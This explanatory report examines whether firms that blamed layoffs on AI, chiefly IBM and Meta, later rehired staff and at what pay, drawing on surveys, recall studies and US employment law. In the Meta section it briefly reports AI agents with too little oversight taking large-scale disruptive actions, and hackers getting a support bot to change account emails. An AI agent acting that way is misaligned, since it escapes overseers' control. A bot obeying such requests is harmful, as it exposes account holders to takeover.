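The number appears to come from an interview that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave to Bloomberg in May 2023. He said IBM would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs such as those in human resources. About 26,000 people worked in roles that did not involve customers, and Krishna could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or 7,800, over five years. Later accounts rounded this up to 8,000.

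Krishna's projection ran to 2028 and did not require 7,800 dismissals. Spread evenly over five years, it came to 1,560 jobs a year, or 6% of the original 26,000. A large company can often lose that many people through resignations and retirements, and IBM said at the time that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. The 26,000 jobs also covered back-office work in general, not just human resources.

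IBM did announce about 3,900 job cuts in January 2023, but it linked them to businesses it had spun off or sold. Those cuts came before Krishna's projection and involved different work, so they can't be the missing 8,000 dismissals.

The second half of the story seems to come from May 2025, when Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings let it invest elsewhere, and that it had hired more programmers and salespeople. Readers who combined this with the older projection could easily misread it to mean that IBM had laid off 8,000 people and rehired at least as many.

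Krishna's figure is about one-fortieth of the one in the story. He also spoke of replacing work, so the employees may have lost their jobs or moved to others inside IBM. The people IBM hired were doing different work, and a clerk who prepares employment verification letters is unlikely to return as a programmer. IBM was therefore not rehiring workers or refilling their old roles, and Krishna presented the hiring as a result of the AI working.

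### IBM's HR assistant and its new recruits

IBM says its HR assistant, AskHR, resolves 94% of common employee queries without a human. As with Klarna's assistant, this figure overstates the work saved. Suppose staff used to spend two minutes on each of 940 simple questions and 45 minutes on each of 60 difficult ones. The simple questions would have taken about 31 hours and the difficult ones 45, so a system that answered all the simple ones would save about two-fifths of the time. IBM would still need people for the difficult questions, and it could have kept them on without sacking and rehiring anyone.

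In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. IBM had rewritten the job descriptions first. Junior programmers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers, and junior HR staff would step in where the chatbot fell short.

The HR posts are the most likely in either company to be refilled roles, since some of these recruits may be doing work that IBM had tried to automate. But IBM did not say how many people it had been hiring before, so tripling that number could mean few hires or many. LaMoreaux's main argument was that a company that stops recruiting beginners will later run short of experienced staff, which would happen even if its chatbot never made a mistake.

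New graduates usually earn less than the experienced staff who used to do similar work. If IBM gives them part of the work that AskHR took over, it may well pay less for that work than it did before, but it would be paying different people.

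## Meta's cancelled plan to replace staff with AI agents

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May 2026. The night before, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called off planning for a second round of cuts in November. TechRadar's column is mainly about that cancelled round. Cancelling it spared the jobs of people who had never left, so Meta could rehire only the workers it dismissed in May.

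The column is based on a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, published on 26 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Paul used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviewed more than 20 people with knowledge of the company.

### Project OT

Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up the plan in January, at their annual retreat in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Small "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee the agents.

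Parts of the idea dated from 2025, when two executives, Alex Schultz and Naomi Gleit, visited Asia and admired how startups there organised themselves around AI. A third executive, Ime Archibong, ran a pilot that year with five "pods", each made up of two or three engineers and a designer. The pods aimed to produce prototypes in four-week sprints, whereas Meta's teams traditionally planned six months at a time, according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*.

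An internal guide, the "AI-Native Playbook", then proposed the model for other teams. Pods of three to five people, all with the job title "builder", would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, and layers of middle management would disappear.

Adopting pods doesn't have to mean layoffs. A team of 12 could split into three pods of four and lose nobody, while a team of ten would shrink by 60% if a single pod of four took over all its work. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June, but that number alone doesn't show how many jobs the change removed.

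Under Project OT, Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November. It would have laid people off, closed vacancies and pushed out employees it considered poor performers. Meta meant to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, according to TechSpot. This would have moved part of the wage bill from many employees to a few specialists, which is a different way to save on wages from rehiring the same people for less.

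### Documents and unnamed sources

Reuters had documents for some parts of this account and relied on unnamed people for others. Meta has since confirmed several of the main points.

| Claim | Evidence in the Reuters report | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents would do much of the daily work, with small teams in charge | One planning document and three unnamed people | Confirmed that Project OT existed |
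| Many teams could shrink by as much as 60% | Two unnamed people | Confirmed the figure, for certain teams only |
| Layoffs could match or exceed the 25% of three years earlier | A personnel executive's projection in an internal document | Said leaders had not worked out the size of the second wave |
| There would be waves in May and November | Planning documents | Confirmed |
| Zuckerberg called off planning for November on 19 May | One internal document | Confirmed that leaders had cancelled the second wave |

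The projected 25% staff cut is the most alarming detail supported by a document. Meta had roughly 80,000 employees in May, so the cut would have been about 20,000 people. The May layoffs removed 8,000, so at least 12,000 more would have had to leave in November or by other means. But this was one executive's estimate, and the document does not show that Zuckerberg had approved it.

Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, suspects that Meta planned to lay off 30% to 40% of the whole company. His suspicion goes beyond the evidence that Reuters published.

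### What Meta said about the 60%

Meta told Reuters it had asked some teams to carry out "a scenario planning exercise" covering transfers, closed vacancies and cuts. It described Project OT as a year-long effort to reduce costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work, such as producing training data for its AI models. Meta said it never intended to cut 60% of its workforce and that the scenarios always included the option of moving people to other jobs, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The exercise excluded several major units, but Meta would not name the ones that took part.

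That answer is reasonable for anyone who thought Meta was about to dismiss 48,000 people. It is less convincing as a description of a routine exercise. Companies do consider options they never use, but Meta carried out the first wave on schedule and stopped the second only hours before it was due. When Reuters first reported in March that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff, the company called the report "speculative". That word is defensible if nobody had settled on a number, but employees would hardly have learned from it that their managers were planning cuts on roughly that scale.

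Meta executives considered cutting individual teams by up to 60%. TechRadar's column wrongly applies that figure to the whole company, describing Meta as trying to turn "a vast portion of its workforce (reportedly 60%)" into AI agents. The difference could be tens of thousands of jobs. For example, if the teams facing that cut employed a third of Meta's staff, cutting each of them by 60% would remove 20% of the workforce, or about 16,000 jobs. Some of the people in those jobs would have moved to other work inside Meta.

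Further down, the column says that Meta "essentially verified 90%" of the Reuters report and disputed only the claim about laying off 60% of the workforce. Reuters had not made that claim, so Meta's denial doesn't contradict the report. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Meta*, a machine-translated Italian article, says instead that the plan would assign 60% of tasks to machines. A team can hand over 60% of its tasks and still need most of its people if the remaining tasks take longer.

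### The May layoffs and transfers

In the week of the layoffs, Meta also moved about 7,000 people into AI work. The laid-off and reassigned workers together made up nearly a fifth of its staff, which agrees with the 20% that Sinkewicz (2026) gives for the whole overhaul in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*.

Many of those who moved joined a new Applied AI unit of 6,500 people. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta had drafted elite engineers into the unit to label data, and that even Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reorganisation "atrocious". Engineers wrote software problems for AI models to practise on, and many of them called this work rote in internal posts. Meta says the unit's data helped train a model it released in July.

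Orosz estimates that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers through transfers to data work, in addition to the layoffs. He says some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled to keep up, partly because the engineers who knew their systems best were gone. TechSpot puts the reduction slightly lower, at up to 30% in some engineering units by the end of May, counting both transfers and layoffs.

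Meta took engineers away from their teams to help train the AI. A team that lost engineers this way may badly need them back, but its shortage doesn't show that AI failed to do their work. Meta could end the shortage by sending them back, without rehiring anybody.

It is harder to say how many of the 8,000 lost their jobs because Meta expected agents to do the work. Cost-cutting was one of the project's stated aims, and Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure this year. Even if each job cost $400,000 a year, a generous assumption, cutting 8,000 would save only $3.2 billion a year, or about 2.5% of that spending. Saving money may still have been a motive, since $3.2 billion is a lot even with Meta's annual profits of $68 billion.

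In July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for dismissal sued the company in California. They allege that it used internal AI systems to choose whom to lay off and that the list targeted people with disabilities or on protected medical and family leave, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions, but that statement does not directly cover dismissals. The allegations concern how Meta chose whom to dismiss, not whether AI could do their work.

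### Why Zuckerberg stopped

Reuters could not find out why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By 19 May he had several reasons to hesitate, but some of the best-known evidence against the plan did not appear until June.

The figures on agents' productivity are an example. In a June post, Bosworth wrote that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. An infrastructure change may be useful without giving users a new feature, but a company that more than triples its code changes would still hope for more than a 36% rise in features.

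The 36% increase in features delivered was far too small to support a plan to cut teams by 60%. With two people doing the work of five, each would have to produce 150% more than before. If the whole 36% came from higher output per person, Meta could have delivered the previous year's number of features with about 26% fewer people. That is close to the personnel executive's projection, but it doesn't account for the extra work the agents caused.

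Meta's infrastructure teams warned as early as March of "reliability warning signs" linked to the surge in AI-generated code. An April post said that agents without enough oversight were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions" that a person would probably not take. Serious technical and security incidents rose 40% from the year before, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%, so the average incident took about a fifth more staff time.

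Code changes rose much faster than incidents, so there may have been fewer incidents per change, and these numbers don't prove that agents made riskier changes than people did. But somebody has to repair each failure, and Meta planned to have far fewer people available. Orosz points out that a healthy rota for emergency repairs needs at least six engineers, so a pod of three to five is too small to run one by itself.

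In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on an account. This serious failure is a good argument against letting a support agent change account details without checking who is asking. It is weaker evidence about Project OT, because the bot was a product for customers and its failure is little evidence of whether engineers can work in smaller teams. The takeovers also happened too late to influence a decision in May.

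Employees had begun to object earlier. The March report of large layoffs alarmed people who had heard nothing from their managers. Leaders mostly avoided the subject with ordinary staff but gave senior managers talking points about roles that would "evolve" because of AI. Meta also required US employees to have software on their devices to record keystrokes and mouse movements, so that agents could learn to use a computer as a person does. Many employees concluded that they were training their replacements.

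Meta employees filled internal forums with complaints, answered executives' posts with pictures of elephants, and put up notices in bathroom stalls encouraging colleagues to protest against the tracking. Efforts to organise workers gained support. The share of favourable answers in Meta's half-yearly staff survey fell from 74% to 55%.

Some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. Analysts expect this year's infrastructure investment to use up the company's operating cash, according to LSEG estimates cited by Reuters. It isn't clear whether this pushed Zuckerberg towards more layoffs or away from them. Investors worried about costs might have welcomed more layoffs, unless they had also lost faith in the technology meant to make them possible.

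Zuckerberg's own explanation came later, at a staff meeting in July, where he said that progress with agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) quotes an earlier Reuters story in which he also said that the company's bets on its new structure had not yet succeeded. He recalled that in January and February executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. His top people had worried that Meta would adapt too slowly.

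Four months before that meeting was early March, so Zuckerberg could have known by 19 May that the agents were behind schedule. His remarks fit the view that disappointing technology helped to stop the November cuts, but he was explaining the restructuring in general, and the protests explain the timing at least as well. He cancelled the planning just before a layoff that was bound to further anger the workforce, and promised the remaining staff more stability. If Meta had been worried only about the agents' slow progress, it could have postponed the second wave without telling anyone.

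### What Meta undid and what it kept

In an internal memo on 12 June, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce around AI and would "almost certainly make more", according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). He wrote that management was looking for new roles for the employees it had moved into AI training, and that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

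Meta then let some of the engineers return to their former teams and improved office perks. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta also paused the tracking programme in June, after the complaints and concerns about employees' privacy.

Meta did not reverse the May layoffs. Its second-quarter filing lists 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving, The Next Web reports. Without them, Meta would have had about 67,500. It also kept its planned spending on AI infrastructure.

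Zuckerberg also continued to believe in agents. In July he predicted that they would bring more benefits within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. Meta has run advertisements about "betting on people", and Zuckerberg has published a 6,500-word essay forecasting plenty of jobs. He also writes in the essay that "company sizes may shrink", so the advertising may not conflict much with a smaller Meta.

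Meta has continued in the same direction since the Reuters investigation. Orosz's newsletter reported around the start of September that the company had moved its workplace messaging to Slack, partly because agents work better with it. In October, Zuckerberg and his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, discussed Meta's AI programme on a podcast. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, puts Meta's bet on AI at more than $100 billion and reports that its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

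Zuckerberg's statement about company-wide layoffs covers only 2026, and it doesn't rule out cuts to particular teams before the year ends. It is unclear whether Meta has made any such cuts since the summer.

### Whether Meta rehired anyone

None of these accounts reports that Meta rehired any of the roughly 8,000 people it laid off in May, though a few may have returned without publicity. The case therefore offers no evidence on whether returning workers earn less.

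The engineers who went back to their old teams don't count as rehires, because they never left Meta's payroll. TechRadar is describing these transfers when it says that Meta "even undid some of the reorg". There seems to be no public information on whether the engineers' pay changed when they moved or when they returned.

The planned November cuts don't fit any of the four ways a cut job can come back either, since Meta never made them. The workers who might have lost their jobs are in a better position than the 45 at Commonwealth Bank, who knew the bank had chosen them, whereas Meta hadn't decided how many people to cut.

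Meta's earlier layoffs are a closer example of a company cutting jobs and then reversing the decision. It dismissed about a quarter of its staff in late 2022 and early 2023. According to Orosz, it then "immediately rehired even more people", and by 2025 its headcount was back at its 2022 level. A company can't rehire more people than it let go, so Orosz means that Meta hired a similar number of workers. He doesn't say how many of them had worked there before or what they earned. Those layoffs also came before Meta had any plan to run its teams with agents.

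Orosz adds that engineers have been leaving Meta by choice since May, and that AI laboratories and rival technology companies are keen to recruit them. If Meta later rehires some of them, they will be boomerang employees who resigned from well-paid jobs, and Meta will probably have to offer them more than they earned before.

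## What returning workers are paid

No known dataset compares people's pay before an AI-attributed layoff with their pay after the same employer rehired them. The company cases don't provide this comparison either. Commonwealth Bank's call centre staff probably stayed in their jobs at the same pay, Klarna's only published pay rate was for different people, and there is no public figure for Ford's returning engineers. A payroll processor such as ADP could make the comparison because it can see what the same person earned at both dates. But it would also need to know which layoffs the employer blamed on AI, and payroll records probably don't show that.

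The remaining evidence is indirect, and news reports tend to treat different kinds of it as the same. A worker may want $90,000, get an offer of $70,000 and settle for $80,000. Only the $80,000 is the worker's pay, but most of the published evidence is about what workers want or what employers offer.

### Pay after ordinary layoffs

The closest available evidence comes from Visier, whose records also supplied the 5.3% rehire rate. In Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs*, people who returned to the employer that had laid them off received an average raise of 5%, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. If Dana received the average raise for returning workers, the utility would now pay about $54,600 for the job, up from $52,000.

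These layoffs were of every kind, and few can have involved AI. The data run from 2018 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. US employers attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI from 2023 to November 2026, but only about 17,000 of those came before 2025.

High performers were also more than twice as likely as others to return, and managers were rehired at a 68% higher rate than staff who managed nobody. Employers presumably pay more to rehire such people than they would to rehire an average employee. Visier's employee records may also miss people who came back as contractors, some of them on worse terms.

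Average pay can also rise when many returning workers take cuts. If four in five got a 10% rise and the rest took a 15% cut, the average would still be a 5% rise. Visier's result makes it unlikely that lower pay is the norm after layoffs in general, but a sizeable minority may still be paid less.

Visier treats the higher pay as a cost to employers. It assumes 83,000 layoffs in the finance industry, a rehire rate of 7.5% and an average salary of $100,000, and calculates that the extra three percentage points would cost about $19 million. That is roughly 0.2% of the $8.3 billion a year those 83,000 people used to earn, so the raises would offset little of what employers saved by cutting the jobs.

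Visier's *The Layoff Boomerang Report* also says that rehired staff "consistently outearn those who stayed in place". This is weaker evidence than the 5% figure. Managers usually earn more than the people they manage, so a rehired group with many managers could outearn those who stayed even if every rehire had taken a pay cut.

The figure is much larger for people who had resigned. BenefitsPRO (2022), citing an earlier Visier study, reported that boomerang employees earned 25% more on average when they returned, and 28% more in the first part of 2022. People who resigned often have another job, so their old employer must beat that salary to rehire them. Promotions also account for part of the increase, since four in ten of the rehired managers had not been managers when they left. *Recall over the Life Cycle* (2022) found that wage changes differ significantly between people who return to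 an employer after unemployment and people who move directly from one job to another. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to what laid-off workers earn when they return.

Some accounts of AI rehiring claim that returning roles pay 20% to 35% more than before. The claim seems to have no source. Both of Visier's figures for people who resigned fall inside that range, so somebody may have taken those figures and widened the range between them slightly, but this is a guess.

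### Recall to a former employer

Economists have studied returning workers for decades. They use the term "recall" for going back to one's last employer after a spell without work. Fujita and Moscarini (2017) found in *Recall and Unemployment* that more than 40% of US workers who went from a job into unemployment later returned to the same employer. Their data came from a large household survey covering 1990 to 2013. Many of these workers expected to return because their layoffs were temporary, but about 20% of workers who lost their jobs with no indication of a recall also went back.

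The survey's 20% rate is almost four times Visier's. The survey covers small firms and seasonal trades, where calling back a familiar worker is easy, whereas Visier's companies are large. If 20% of the workers affected by the 176,000 AI cuts announced in the United States from January 2025 to October 2026 had returned, that would be about 35,000 people, compared with 9,300 at Visier's rate. The lower figure still seems safer for AI layoffs because big companies announced many of them.

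Only 3% of recalled workers changed occupation, compared with more than half of those who joined a new employer. The recalled workers had also spent longer in their last job, six years on average compared with three.

The survey also covered hourly wages. The averages below are adjusted for inflation and are for people who lost their jobs permanently and then found work, in the survey panels that began between 1996 and 2008.

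| Where they next worked | Pay change after up to three months without work | Pay change after four months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Their old employer | 2% lower | 2% lower |
| A new employer | 3% lower | 11% lower |

People who went back to their old employer took a 2% pay cut in real terms, and the cut was no larger for those who had been out of work longer. On a salary of $80,000, that is $1,600 a year. The average worker who joined a new employer after a long search lost about $8,800.

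The averages give no sign that a longer gap hurts returning workers' pay, even though savings run down over time and employers can take advantage of that. However, they include only people who accepted an offer. Someone who refused to go back for 25% less is not counted, so the table shows that accepted offers were decent, but the rejected ones may have been much worse.

Visier's 5% rise and the survey's 2% loss both leave the typical returning worker within a few percent of their old pay. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks because Visier doesn't appear to have adjusted for inflation, its rehires were unusually valuable to their employers, and its data are more recent.

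Kodrzycki, in *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement*, followed Massachusetts workers who had lost their jobs permanently in the early 1990s and enrolled in a federal retraining programme. About 4% returned to their old employers, according to Fujita and Moscarini. These workers are a good parallel for AI layoffs in one respect, because nobody had expected their employers to need them again. Their annual earnings fell substantially when they returned. But a decade later, workers who had never gone back were still earning 11% to 17% less a year than those who had.

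Annual earnings can fall even when the rate of pay does not. Someone who returns in July on full salary earns only half a year's pay that year, and someone who returns for three days a week earns less at the same hourly rate. So the Massachusetts result is consistent with the small change in hourly wages in the national survey.

Research on Germany is less encouraging. Leenders (2024), in *Recall and the Scarring Effects of Job Displacement*, used administrative records and found that recalled workers lost about as much in the long run as those who went elsewhere, and slightly more in the short run. His explanation is that recalled workers lose fewer of their skills while out of work but are more likely to lose the job again. Workers returning after an AI layoff have particular reason to worry about a second layoff, because an employer whose chatbot failed may well try a better one later.

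### What going elsewhere costs

A returning worker will compare any offer with what other employers would pay, which for long-serving staff can be much less than the old salary. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), found that experienced workers who left struggling firms had long-term losses averaging 25% of their yearly earnings.

The data came from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1992 version of the paper, Jacobson and colleagues describe workers who had spent at least six years at the same firm, most of them in their thirties or forties. They counted a layoff as a mass layoff if the firm had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak. Six years after leaving, these workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected. Those who found a job in the same narrow industry did little better, losing 18% to 20%. Manufacturing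 workers who left manufacturing lost 38%.

The losses began about three years before the layoff, partly because the workers spent more time on temporary layoff. A researcher who used only the final year's pay as the baseline would therefore have found a loss nearly 50% smaller. Researchers studying AI layoffs could understate losses in the same way. If the utility had cut Dana's overtime for a year while it tested the chatbot, "the same pay as before" would mean her already reduced pay.

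Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and the study estimates that losses would have been about 30% smaller in a stronger job market. American unemployment is now about 4%, so workers laid off by healthy companies might lose less than the Pennsylvanians did, unless AI has also reduced other employers' demand for their skills.

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) attributes more than half of the loss to the end of a valuable match between a particular worker and a particular employer. Dana, for instance, may know which of the utility's old tariffs produce wrong bills, but another company has its own tariffs and wouldn't pay for that knowledge. Losing an employer that paid everybody well explained only 17% of the loss, and most of the workers moved to employers that paid just as generously.

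Going back puts Dana in a job that fits Dana's experience again, so the old employer can afford to pay more than anyone else would. But the employer also knows that Dana has no better option elsewhere, so both sides have some bargaining power.

### A bargaining example

Fujita and Moscarini's model uses a standard theory called Nash bargaining to set wages. In its simplest form, the worker and the employer split the gain from reaching an agreement equally:

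pay = worker's best alternative + ½ × (value to the firm − worker's best alternative)

A returning worker's best alternative is what they could get elsewhere. Their value to the firm is the most it would pay rather than do without them.

Suppose an analyst used to earn $80,000 and their best alternative now pays $60,000, a 25% drop that matches the average loss in Pennsylvania. The firm has learned what its software can't do and would pay up to $95,000 to rehire them. If the two sides split the $35,000 difference evenly, the analyst returns at $77,500, about 3% less than before.

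If the analyst has an offer of $75,000 elsewhere and is worth $110,000 to the firm, there is again $35,000 to share. But the pay is now $92,500, a rise of almost 16%.

The formula does not include the old salary. With an equal split, the returning analyst earns less than before whenever the alternative and the value to the firm add up to less than $160,000, twice the old salary. A worker with poor prospects elsewhere can still get a raise if the firm needs them enough, and a worker with good prospects will take a cut only if the firm doesn't need them much.

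A weak job market alone isn't enough to cause a large pay cut. For the analyst's pay to fall by 15%, to $68,000, with the alternative still at $60,000, the analyst's value to the firm would have to be $76,000, which is less than the firm used to pay. That could happen if AI now does part of the job, if business is slow, or if the firm can easily find someone else. Suppose an equally good newcomer would do the job for $70,000. The firm then has no reason to pay the analyst more than that, and an equal split gives $65,000, a cut of 19%.

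But at that point the firm and the analyst have only $10,000 to gain between them by agreeing, instead of $35,000. A slightly better offer from elsewhere, or lingering anger about the layoff, could easily end the talks, and the firm would hire the newcomer without much regret. Employers that can impose big pay cuts on returning workers often have the least need to rehire them. This may be one reason the recalled workers in the survey lost so little pay on average.

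An equal split is only an assumption. If the analyst has run out of savings and gets a quarter of the gain in the first example, the pay is $68,750, a 14% cut, even though the firm badly needs the work done. The Next Web's headline is most plausible in this situation, which requires both an employer that wants this particular person and a worker who can't afford to wait.

Employers can misjudge their bargaining power. Maria Colacurcio, chief executive of the software company Syndio, wrote in a Fortune commentary that Syndio laid off several people in May 2026 and asked others to take on more responsibility and a sales quota. She assumed they would accept because jobs were scarce, but several of them resigned within a few months.

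In August, Syndio rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist it had laid off in May. He is one of the few people named in these accounts who clearly returned to an employer that had laid them off, although he applied for a newly opened role and did not get his old one back. The cuts were part of a redesign around AI, but Colacurcio does not say in her commentary that software had taken over his work. She also does not say what he now earns.

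### What workers say they want

The most quoted figures on pay after AI layoffs show what workers want, not what they are paid. In SHL's survey, 51% wanted a substantial pay increase before returning, 42% wanted guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted openness about how the employer would use AI in their role. These figures add up to 133%, so many people must have chosen more than one condition. The same survey's estimate of how many workers employers had asked back was far too high to be believed.

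News reports describe these people differently. Hong calls them "returnees", Tilo calls them employees replaced by AI, and Canadian HR Reporter gives the 51% as a share of "workers". According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), the questions concerned the roughly 326 respondents who said that AI replaced them and that their employer then asked them back. On that basis, 51% is about 166 people in two countries. If SHL had asked its whole sample, 51% would be more than 1,000 people.

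The smaller group seems more likely, but "returnees" can't be right. In the same results, 8% said they would not return under any circumstances, and someone who had already returned would hardly say that.

Everyone in SHL's survey had a job when they answered, so it excluded people still unemployed after an AI layoff, who are the most likely to accept lower pay. The survey therefore probably makes workers look more demanding than they are as a group.

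Even so, Hong's headline about workers "demanding higher pay" fits only about half of the respondents. About 41% would apparently return without a substantial rise, assuming those who would refuse outright did not also ask for one. Roughly 30% of the American respondents wanted an apology or an acknowledgement from the company's leaders, SmarterArticles reports.

Tilo presents SHL's results as support for Gartner's warning that rehiring will cost employers more, but they support it only in that workers will ask for more pay. SHL's Lucy Beaumont says that businesses rehire the same experts "at a far greater cost", but the results quoted in these reports do not include what any returning worker was paid.

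The demand for job security also affects pay. Suppose a returning worker on $80,000 has a one in five chance of losing the job again after six months and then finding nothing for the rest of the year. The expected pay for the year is $72,000, so the worker could sensibly prefer a guaranteed $75,000. Payroll data would show a 6% pay cut, even though the worker had chosen the job with the higher expected pay.

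Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggests that returning workers ask for a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause, so that the employer has to pay if it ends the job within the year (Bussewitz). He also thinks they could offer to check the AI's work and use the larger role to argue for a raise.

### What employers have offered

A Quartz article has the best examples of former staff getting low offers. A copywriter it calls Jay left a technology firm in 2023 after 15 years. A year later, his old department head asked him to do a month-long project. He quoted a twelfth of his former annual salary and benefits, and the company said it had no budget. Eighteen months after that, it asked him to train junior staff at one-third of his old pay, paid hourly and without benefits. When he asked for more, though still less than he used to earn, the offer disappeared.

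Sam, a wellness director for a school district in Colorado, lost her job in a reorganisation. At the meeting where she learned this, managers showed her the description of a new "wellness specialist" job. The district soon advertised it at $50,000 less than her salary, and she did not apply.

The third case comes from Michael Weiss, a Los Angeles lawyer who defends employers. A company offered a former manager their old job at 15% less pay. The manager accused the company of retaliation and demanded $117,250, which Weiss says he got down to $1,000.

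All three cases are offers, which Jay and Sam did not take. The article does not say whether the manager did. None of the three is described as a layoff attributed to AI, and Jay may not have been laid off. Sam's case is closest to The Next Web's headline, since her employer cut a job and then wanted similar work done for much less. But she never came back, and the school district's budget could explain what happened as well as any other cause.

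A Quartz article gives some evidence of how AI could lead to low offers. Chris Mitchell, whose firm Intelus builds remote teams for American companies, told Quartz that some managers assume AI tools will halve production time and "then they price to that assumption". Amanda Augustine, a career coach at TopResume, had also seen more of these offers, often for half the money. She said some employers expect AI to do the routine part of creative work and want a former employee only for the rest.

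A hypothetical copywriter earned $60,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $30 an hour. The manager expects AI to halve the hours and offers $30,000, so the hourly rate looks unchanged. If checking and rewriting the AI's drafts brings the total to 1,600 hours, the copywriter earns $18.75 an hour, a cut of 37.5%. A company can make this mistake in good faith, but overestimating AI also leads companies to cut too many jobs, and an employer that has just done so should be wary of overestimating it again.

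Mitchell advises agreeing on deliverables, revisions and formats in writing before naming a price. That would protect the copywriter in this example better than a higher hourly rate would, because the dispute is about how much work there is.

### Falling pay for exposed work

Pay for a kind of work can fall even if nobody is laid off and rehired. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo Global Management studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared changes in pay there with those in less exposed occupations. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in the exposed occupations, but there was no statistically significant effect on employment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s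 AI*.

The pay gap was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 4% for the second-highest. The top quarter showed no significant effect. Slok and Edlich estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for about 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

That result could matter to returning workers because it affects what they could earn elsewhere. If other employers now pay 6.7% less, the analyst could earn about $56,000 elsewhere instead of $60,000, and the bargained pay in the first example drops from $77,500 to about $75,500. So a returning worker would lose less than someone who has to start elsewhere, as long as the old employer still values the returning worker as much as before.

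The finding is also disputable. The researchers could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and they relied on data about the use of one company's AI. A review of research that Reuters reported in July found little evidence in most datasets that wages had fallen across the economy, although that doesn't rule out a fall in particular occupations. Most importantly, an occupation's average pay depends on who works in it. If Dana leaves and the utility hires a newcomer for $46,000, the average falls without anyone taking a pay cut.

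A company's average pay can fall even if no returning worker takes a pay cut. Suppose an employer cuts ten jobs that each pay $60,000. It then rehires four of the workers at $60,000 and sends the other six jobs offshore at $20,000 each. The ten jobs now cost $360,000 in wages instead of $600,000, so average pay has fallen by 40%. The six offshore jobs would fit Forrester's forecast of jobs "returning offshore or at lower wages", but a headline saying that workers were paid less to come back would be wrong, because all four returned at their old pay.

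American wage statistics wouldn't show the fall either, because they exclude workers abroad. They would show six fewer jobs and the same average pay of $60,000.

Average pay can also rise when every returning worker takes a pay cut. If the four came back at $54,000 and the employer replaced the other six with two AI specialists on $90,000, average pay would be $66,000. The employer could truthfully report a 10% rise in average pay, even though each of the four would be earning 10% less than before.

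## What the law says about cutting a job and refilling it for less

A firm employs 400 people at a single site. In mid-January 2026 it dismisses its 50 support staff, who each earn 40,000 a year in the local currency, and says AI will now answer customers. In June it advertises the same work at 34,000, 15% less. Refilling all 50 jobs at that salary would save the firm 300,000 a year.

Whether an employer can legally cut a job and refill it for less depends on the country. It often also depends on whether the managers sincerely expected the software to do the work or used AI as an excuse to hire cheaper staff, and the June advertisement would look the same in either case.

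### United States

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. (Montana is the main exception.) Overestimating a chatbot and wanting a smaller wage bill are both allowed reasons. The firm can therefore dismiss the 50 workers in January and hire new people for less in June, without considering the workers it let go.

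The firm may have to warn its support staff before laying them off. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' written notice of large layoffs. Fifty job losses at one site count as a mass layoff only if they affect at least a third of the full-time staff there, and here they affect an eighth. But the Act also applies when an employer closes an "operating unit" and at least 50 people lose their jobs, so the firm probably owes notice for closing its whole support department.

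An employer that fails to give notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, or about $6,600 in wages here. The Act does not give anyone a right to return, and it does not regulate what the firm pays in June.

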